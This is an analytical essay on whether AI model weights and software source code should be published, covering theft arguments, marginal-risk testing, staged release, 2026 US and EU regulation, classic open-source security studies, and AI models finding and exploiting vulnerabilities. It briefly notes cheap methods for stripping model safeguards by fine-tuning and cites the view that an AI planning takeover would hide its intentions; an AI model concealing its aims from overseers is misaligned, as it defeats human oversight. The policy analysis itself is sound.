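He also answered people who wanted American models closed to keep them from China. One was Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Just Security reports that McCaul backed the ENFORCE Act, which could have stopped American developers from releasing weights, saying it was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

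Zuckerberg thought closing models would not keep them from America's adversaries. He wrote that those adversaries were good at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies did little to make it harder. If every model were closed, he argued, a few big companies and the country's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

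At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which is too much for most thumb drives but fits on a portable disk. A thief could therefore carry the file away, though its size gives little indication of how hard it would be to reach the file and copy it unnoticed.

Meta no longer follows the policy the essay defended. In April 2025 the company released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but only previewed the largest, Behemoth, as PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* reported. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing the weights.

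Meta began to publish model weights again in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two powerful desktop computers working together. Meta gave this model extra safety training because outsiders would be able to modify it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Meta keeps its strongest model closed. It had announced that newer model a few days before releasing Muse Spark Open and described it as a rival to the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude, as TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reported.

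Meta's business has changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing its models cost it little. By July 2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 and undercutting its competitors, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg bases his argument on the balance of power, saying that no company, government or AI system should control superintelligence alone. He does not make the claim about theft there. He supports export controls on chips and calls even a two-month lead over foreign developers "incredibly valuable". A developer that published its best model immediately would give up that lead, but one that waited until it had built a better model would keep at least part of it.

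### If rivals will steal the models anyway

In a March 2024 exchange on the social network X, two venture capitalists had already argued about theft. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, accused Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied on 2 March, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He said that AI mattered even more to national security than the atomic bomb project had, according to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024).

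Andreessen replied the next day by taking the comparison literally. He wrote that the Manhattan Project had vetted its staff, watched them constantly and posted armed guards, while OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". A Chinese agent could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He assumed that all such American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night.

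Andreessen made this remark as part of a thought experiment and offered no evidence of a break-in, so people who quote it as testimony misread it. The thought experiment concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, and he then called every part of it absurd. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen wanted to show the folly of closed development, not to bring in the state. Khosla did not dispute that security was poor. He agreed that the government should help the most advanced AI companies with security and require them to accept that help.

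Khosla therefore wanted better locks, as Aschenbrenner did a few months later, while Zuckerberg looked at the same weakness and concluded that America should publish. The likelihood of theft cannot settle the matter alone, and a little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose a hostile state has a probability *p* of stealing a closed model and would do harm *S* with it. Publication gives that state the model for certain, which adds an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *S*. It also gives the model to criminals, terrorists and weaker states that could not have stolen it, and they do further harm *C*. If *B* is everything good that comes of publication, then publication is worthwhile only when

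*B* > (1 − *p*) × *S* + *C*

If theft is certain, *p* is 1 and the harm from the hostile state drops out of the sum, because it would have happened anyway. *C* remains, however good the spies are. So even if some states will get the model, it does not follow that everyone may as well have it. Zuckerberg also needs to assume that the good done by allies, universities and small firms would outweigh the harm done by people who could not have stolen the model.

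This premise is reasonable for some models and some fears. If the fear is that China's army will overtake America's, the main concern is a state with capable spies, and a few criminals also getting the model makes little difference. The premise is much harder to accept for a model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, because the group could not have broken into a data centre to steal it.

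Zuckerberg supported it in 2024 by arguing that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions would use their greater computing power to hold smaller bad actors in check. But this repeats the claim about defence, so the argument from theft depends on that claim. Extra computing power is also more useful against a hacker than against an epidemic.

If anything, this calculation favors the argument from theft, because it treats a stolen model as equal to a published one. A spy may get the file months late or only once, and the spy's government may have to hide what it has. Every company in the rival country can get a published model immediately, legally and for free. Secrecy also excludes universities and small firms less completely than Zuckerberg implied. They can usually pay to use a closed model, although they cannot alter it or run it privately. They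 are shut out altogether only when a developer restricts a model to chosen customers.

Zuckerberg's point is strongest when a government plans to rely on secrecy to stay ahead of a state that has already infiltrated its AI developers. Keeping the weights closed then hinders the government's own universities far more than its rival. By 2026, the signatories of the open letter were making a much weaker claim about theft, only that closed models "can be breached".

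### The signatories' interests

Many of the signatories stood to gain from what they recommended. Fortune points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large customers, are trying to rely less on Nvidia. Replit, which sells tools built on other companies' models, would like those models to be cheaper, and its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Muse Spark Open through their cloud services.

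OpenAI's interest is less obvious. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a democratic coalition built around closed, controlled models, according to ChinaTalk. Fortune suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. Signing the letter did not commit OpenAI or Google to publish anything. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, he said the world needed "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

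Like Anthropic's, these motives do not refute the argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, and to notice when a company's conduct follows its revenue more closely than its principles. Meta's conduct does, because the company praises wide distribution but withholds the model that competes for paying customers. Zuckerberg's position on distillation, that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe", would also suit a company that is behind its competitors.

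Some support comes from outside the industry. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, and that shared access helps protect voting and benefits systems from hackers (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). But he added that if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit.

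## The case for deciding by tested capability

A small model that translates menus and a large one that can break into computer networks may both have open weights, but few people who fear the large one would ban the small one. Some researchers therefore want to judge each model by how much it would add to what an attacker can already do, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Amodei's call for mandatory testing of open and closed models and the main AI bills before the US Congress follow this principle.

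### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. A chatbot that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds no marginal risk, however alarming the facts are. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face, but critics of open weights can use the method just as well.

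The framework has six steps. One of the examples the authors worked through was the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they would use a model to search programs for flaws they could exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of odd input until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
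3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect a system in layers so that one flaw is not enough to get in. They also run the search tools on their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded in automating the search with one. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably spot this kind of misuse, because defenders make the same requests.
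5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

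The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Many open image models run on a phone or laptop, users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and people had already used them to do harm. A small, cheap model can therefore fail a test that a much larger one passes.

By 2026 the assumptions about software flaws looked much less safe. Tom's Hardware reported that in April Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The head start this gave defenders ended when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Judgments about open models in general go out of date fast, but a judgment about one model should last longer because the weights of Llama 2, for example, are no better at finding flaws than they were in 2023.

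The framework is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding what to do about them. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not provide enough evidence to show that open models had increased the risk. Somebody still has to decide whether to release a model when the evidence is insufficient. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

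The result also depends on what the tester compares the model with. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard shifts as new models are released. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases in danger add up. Ten releases that each make attackers 10 per cent more effective would together make them about 2.6 times as effective.

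Comparing a model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and textbooks, would measure the total increase in danger. But regulators who used only that baseline could block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. They probably also need a comparison with what is currently available, to measure what one more release would change.

### Release in stages

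Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose in their report *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This reverses the burden of proof favored by Kapoor and colleagues, who wanted evidence that a release adds danger.

Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a model's safety to evidence. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded the threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, an isolated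 environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights. The proposal leaves open the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open release.

Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of this plan, because copies can leak, as happened with the first Llama model. A sandbox avoids that problem, but its users still depend on whoever runs it, so they get little of the independence that supporters of open weights want.

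The case for common standards is stronger. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, as Özcan and colleagues partly concede, so DeepSeek's model may not have been dangerous. Still, the comparison shows that one company can publish what another might have withheld, and that outsiders have no shared test for judging which was right.

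### What a test can miss

The main objection to all such schemes is that they test a model as it is before release. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, connect it to better software or use it in ways nobody had thought of.

Supporters of testing reply that testers can modify the model themselves first, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks. This answers the worry about stripped safeguards well, because the methods for stripping them are cheap and well known. Testers should probably try innocent changes too, since *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

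The reply works less well for better tools that appear later, because testers can try only those that already exist. They could allow for this by rejecting any open release that came close to the danger threshold. A closed model would need a smaller margin, because its provider can correct a mistake. Even a regulator with no view about openness would then have good reason to approve a model as a service but reject the release of its weights.

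### Waiting for a warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligent AI, argues against spending effort on a ban on open weights before any disaster. He predicts that open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but he thinks the public resents precautions against a disaster that has not happened and overreacts once one has. He concludes that campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

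He puts an AI takeover in that class, because a system planning one would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes crimes that people commit with open weights. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. He also notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups and individuals is zero. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so that someone's anthrax letters kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban open weights.

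Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Suppose attacks happen at random, on average once every two years, and AI takes one year to go from the first point to the second. The chance of no attack that year, and so no warning, is *e*^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If they became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to *e*^(−2), or about 14 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but a one-in-seven chance is still high when the next attack could be catastrophic. His other reply, that hacking alone would alarm people enough, seems stronger because hacking is so common.

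A ban imposed after a warning would also leave the model that caused the alarm in circulation, along with any better model published before the ban. Waiting is therefore much safer if models improve slowly.

Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and thinks this lead would give people time to prepare if open models threatened a takeover. The lead could also help against misuse, because tests on today's closed models would give governments an early idea of what open models will soon be able to do. Governments could then act before anyone dies.

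### The law in late 2026

No American federal law requires a developer to have a model tested before release. Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' skill at cyberattacks and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence and does not mention open weights. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for biological, chemical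 and cyberattack risks before release.

On 4 August, officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the new tests, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so no official text could confirm either report. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, added that exempt models might still face review if their abilities improved sharply.

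If the reports are right, the government is choosing which models to test by how companies release them rather than by capability. This matters less for Chinese models, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer them early and American officials can test the weights once they are public. The government gives up more with American open-weight models, because a test can prevent a dangerous release only if it comes before publication.

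In September the heads of the leading American AI companies signed an accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits, though it too was voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Congress is considering stricter rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much they require:

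- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to assess it.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

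The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The total includes operations used in any later "substantial modification", so heavy retraining could bring a smaller open model under the Act. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill that defines danger by its consequences. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

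Supporters of open weights fear that such powers would end open release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that no law can let everyone publish any model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. He is right that open models can't be completely exempt, but testing could also encourage openness. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting leading companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk tests, on a regular schedule.

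The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models, open or closed, must test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning later users about the risks, because they can hardly monitor a model once it is released.

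The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Computing power is easy to count before anyone tests a model, but it is a rough guide to danger because distillation can produce a capable model with much less. The EU Act therefore also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

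## Does hiding source code make software harder to attack?

Access to a program's source code helps people find its flaws faster, whether they want to fix them or exploit them. Supporters of open source emphasize the benefit to people fixing flaws, while Jim Allchin, defending Microsoft's secrecy in 2002, emphasized the risk of exploitation. They disagree about which group gains more from reading the code. Their dispute concerns attacks that exploit a product's flaws, not misuse by its users.

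### A model in which openness makes no difference

In the 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that, under simple assumptions, opening source code helps attackers and defenders equally, so the gains cancel out.

He began with a rule engineers had learned from experience, that a large program will run for 10,000 hours between failures only after people have tested it for at least that long. Testers find the flaws that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining flaws take longer to find. They soon notice a flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes, but one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours will probably survive a year of testing.

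The mathematics is short. Suppose a flaw makes the program fail ε times an hour on average, where ε is usually a tiny number. The chance that testers have still not found it after *t* hours is *e*^(−ε*t*), so on average it still adds ε × *e*^(−ε*t*) to the program's failure rate. Anderson derived that the number of flaws near each value of ε is roughly proportional to *K*/ε, so rare flaws greatly outnumber common ones. Multiplying the two makes ε cancel, and adding up over all values of ε gives

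failure rate ≈ ∫ *K* *e*^(−ε*t*) *d*ε = *K*/*t*

The constant *K* measures how bad the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate but never brings it to zero.

Now suppose that publishing the source code makes flaws λ times easier to find. Attackers search λ times faster. But the testers also worked λ times faster, so their *t* hours removed as many flaws as λ*t* hours would have done without the source code. Attackers therefore find flaws at a rate of

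λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*

which is the same as if the code had stayed private.

For example, if *K* = 1, testing lasts 1,000 hours and λ = 10, an attacker finds a flaw in the closed code about once in 1,000 hours. Once the code is open, testing cuts the underlying rate to 1/10,000, but the attacker works ten times faster, so the rate is still 1/1,000. Opening the code changes the rate by the ratio of the attackers' gain to the defenders' gain. If defenders gain only a factor of 4, perhaps because they find flaws ten times faster but fix only four in ten, the rate rises to 10 × 1/4,000, or one flaw in 400 hours. If defenders gain a factor of 10 and attackers only 4, it falls to one in 2,500 hours.

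Anderson's later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, corrected readers who took this to mean that openness never matters. His proof assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that each flaw is fixed as soon as someone finds it. He compared it to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. In practice, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums by auctioning mobile phone frequencies, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Such a theorem is useful because people can look for the causes of these differences in the assumptions that fail.

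### Slow patches, few reviewers and reluctant vendors

The assumption that flaws are repaired instantly is the most obviously wrong. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes, which found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it. Customers also delay installing updates, because an update may break something they depend on. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

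Reviewers are also scarcer than the number of users suggests. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and few will study the Linux code for smartcard readers as closely as a hostile government might. If a program has a million flaws, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of searching, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. Even a defender who spends a million hours has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found that particular flaw. When flaws are numerous and rare, the attacker has the advantage whether the code is open or closed.

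The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that if attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaw, publishing and fixing one may do more harm than good. The patched program is hardly safer, because so many flaws remain, while an attacker can easily break into any unpatched copy.

Vendors' incentives weaken the case for closed code. Anderson's team often found that companies kept quiet about flaws until bad publicity forced them to act. One vendor had nine months' notice before the team published and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Customers who have the source code can at least try to fix flaws themselves.

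Secrecy can also leave a whole technology untested. For about 20 years banks relied on special processors to protect the PINs of cash machine users, and few people outside the industry took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors lost most of their value as protection. Obscurity had delayed both the attacks and the discovery that the design was weak.

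Anderson suspected that Linux had some advantage. Linux and Windows each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should therefore have been that much better tested. He inferred that Linux made up the difference with better code or more effective testing. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the number of reports also depends on how many people look for vulnerabilities and which ones the maintainers choose to announce.

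### The long-run case for openness, and its exception

*Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) argues that openness is better for security in the long run. The paper distinguishes a program's security, meaning the number and severity of its flaws, from its exposure, meaning the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the code creates no new flaws, so security stays the same at first, but exposure rises because attackers can see the existing flaws.

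Opening a program's source code should make it more secure in the long run. Users can look for flaws themselves or hire anyone they choose to do it, share their fixes, and remove parts they don't need. They can also keep repairing a product that its maker has abandoned, which customers of Windows NT 4.0 could not do. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code have a reason to take more care. A closed program may look safe only because its customers haven't heard about the flaws that attackers are using.

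Hoepman and Jacobs state this more confidently than their evidence allows. They rely on a single 2001 article for the claim that open projects release patches almost twice as fast. They admit that public code may attract no qualified reviewer, while attackers will certainly read it. They also limit their argument to general-purpose computers and say that different considerations may apply to software embedded in other machines, which owners often cannot update.

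Anderson's model shows why that exception matters for AI. Suppose insiders with full access test a program for 1,000 hours, with *K* = 1 and λ = 10 as before, and nobody can change it after release. Outsiders with full access will then find a flaw about once every 1,000 hours, while those without it will take about 10,000 hours. In ordinary software, this benefit of secrecy soon fades because thousands of customers keep testing the product and the maker keeps patching it. If repairs never reach the released copies, the benefit lasts as long as the secrecy is maintained.

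Anyone who prefers an old copy of published weights can keep using it after an improved version is released, though a company that runs a chatbot on the weights can install the new version.

### What comparisons of real software found

Records of known flaws do not show that either open or closed software is clearly safer. One set of records covers eight open and nine closed programs, all widely used, including Windows, Linux, Internet Explorer, Firefox, and several web servers and databases. By early 2009, the median share of published flaws without a patch was 17.6 per cent for the open programs and 30.4 per cent for the closed ones.

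The closed programs varied widely, though. Microsoft had left only 4 per cent of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but about two-thirds of those in its browser and email program. Each company's policy therefore mattered more than whether its code was public. Open projects mainly avoided the worst records. Their flaws also tended to be less severe, but with so few programs that difference could easily be due to chance.

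These figures leave out unpublished flaws, including any that a company had fixed silently. They also don't reliably measure how long customers waited for a patch, because the dates in the public database were often wrong.

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of flaws. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed two years of alerts, 400 million in all, from the intrusion detection systems of 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. He matched the alerts to known vulnerabilities and sorted the affected products by hand into open and closed. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open software about three days sooner than in closed software, and the attempts spread roughly 50 per cent further.

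Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, disputed this within days in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010). He pointed out that a single popular flaw in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the whole result. Microsoft released its patches in monthly bundles, so an attacker needed to exploit only one flaw from each bundle, whereas open projects released patches one at a time. He also objected that the data left out zero-days, which intrusion detectors are poorly suited to recognising.

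Even if Ransbotham's result is right, it covers only part of the question. His alerts show what attackers did with already known flaws, and he accepts in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* that public review may remove flaws before release. Open software could have fewer flaws and still suffer faster attacks on each of them.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Smith, 2010) used up to a decade of data to study the period between a product's release and the discovery of its first few vulnerabilities. Factors outside the software influenced this period much more than the software's own properties did. That makes it hard to compare Windows with Linux, because the two differ in age, users and value to criminals as well as in who can read the code. Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into an open and a closed version. This would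 remove most of those differences, but such splits are uncommon.

### Flaws and impostors in open projects

Eric Raymond popularised the idea that with enough readers every bug is obvious to somebody. This depends on people reading the code. Even in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for careful review, half of the flaws in one early version lasted at least 2.6 years before anyone reported them.

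Two later failures were much more damaging. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A programmer had forgotten to check the stated length of a message against its real length, so an attacker could send a short message, claim it was longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. The flawed code had been public for about two years, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer.

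Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. If an attacker got a program to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it into a login form, the program would fetch and run the attacker's code. The feature responsible had been public since 2013. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell as cases where one defect in a widely reused component endangered everything built on it. Closed products also contained the affected components, so keeping a product's own code private did not protect its customers from either flaw.

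Open projects also accept work from strangers, some of whom are malicious. Hoepman and Jacobs recount that in November 2003 Linux developers discovered a back door, a hidden way in, that someone had disguised as a harmless error check. A much slower attempt began in 2021, when a person using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work to xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired volunteer who ran the project to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 put a back door into two releases. It could have given the attacker control of a great many servers.

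Part of that back door was in the packaged releases but not in the public code that reviewers normally read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet installed the affected versions. Because the project was open, Jia Tan was able to join it, and Freund was able to trace the delay to its cause without asking anyone's permission. Many researchers suspect that a state was responsible, but nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

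In March 2026 attackers compromised axios, a very widely used JavaScript package for exchanging data over the web. Researchers attributed the attack to North Korea. Like Jia Tan, the attackers deceived someone who could publish new versions, so they didn't need to find a flaw in the code. A company can vet its developers, although a spy can also apply for a job there, but an open project with one or two unpaid maintainers can seldom vet anyone.

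### What AI changed

By 2026 language models could read source code for vulnerabilities, which was ending the shortage of readers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and checked its guesses on its own. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that allowed an attacker to crash machines remotely. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

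Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that had been exploitable since 2010. Human reviewers and automatic tools had missed it, even though FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested open-source programs. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

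The model also found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, including some that let the researchers take full control of smartphones. The researchers gave it compiled programs, from which it reconstructed plausible source code, then asked it to search that code for vulnerabilities and check its findings against the compiled programs. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) mentions a program for the Apple IIe computer printed in 1986 as raw numbers. A model worked out its logic, added labels and comments, and found a security hole. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of finished video games.

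Hiding source code was useful largely because reverse engineering used to be slow. In Anderson's terms, λ is falling towards 1 for any program that customers can copy, so secrecy makes less difference to both attackers and defenders. Carlini and colleagues do not report how much harder the model's work was without the original code, so the size of secrecy's remaining advantage is unknown.

Maintainers have not patched vulnerabilities as fast as AI has found them. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. By June, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine, in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI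 Era*, that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. IT Pro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* reports that Jazzband, a group that maintained Python software, closed after AI-generated contributions made its open membership unworkable.

The reports have improved. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January because so many were worthless, but later came to value AI for finding flaws. Somebody still has to sort and check the reports, even good ones, before a repair can start. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open projects.

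Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The duplicate reports burden the people reading the list, but they also weaken Rescorla's argument against fixing flaws. If defenders and attackers use similar models and find the same flaws, each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker was about to use.

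The repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, and it chose 40 as promising and built working attacks from more than half of those. Open projects are particularly vulnerable because they often correct their public code before users receive a new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn such public clues into attacks, which makes it harder to keep a flaw quiet until the patch is ready. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that maintainers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the versions people use, a kind of gap that used to be very hard to find and is now easy to find.

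Closed products have a milder form of the same problem, because an attacker can compare a program before and after a patch. Anthropic's team also used Mythos Preview to build working attacks from recently disclosed flaws in open-source Firefox and the closed-source core of Windows. According to the Atlantic Council, this took hours and cost about $2,000 per attack.

### Projects that closed their code

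Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026 after publishing it for five years. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". FOSS Force replied that closing the code was security through obscurity, which had never worked well and would work even less well against AI.

Hiding source code offers more protection when a company runs the software on its own servers. Customers of Windows receive the compiled program, which a model can take apart. A company that hosts its software can keep even the compiled program from attackers, who must then probe the service from outside, which is slower and easier to notice. Cal.com's old code is still in circulation, but it becomes a poorer guide as programmers replace it, and new code tends to contain the most bugs. By closing its code, Cal.com also loses outside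 reviewers, so it must find the flaws itself before attackers do.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, followed in May. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), it acted after receiving reports of vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. In an internal note, it told teams to make their public code repositories private unless they obtained an exception. Estimates of the number closed by mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. Independent researchers had already copied the code. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, added in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers could still study the running systems.

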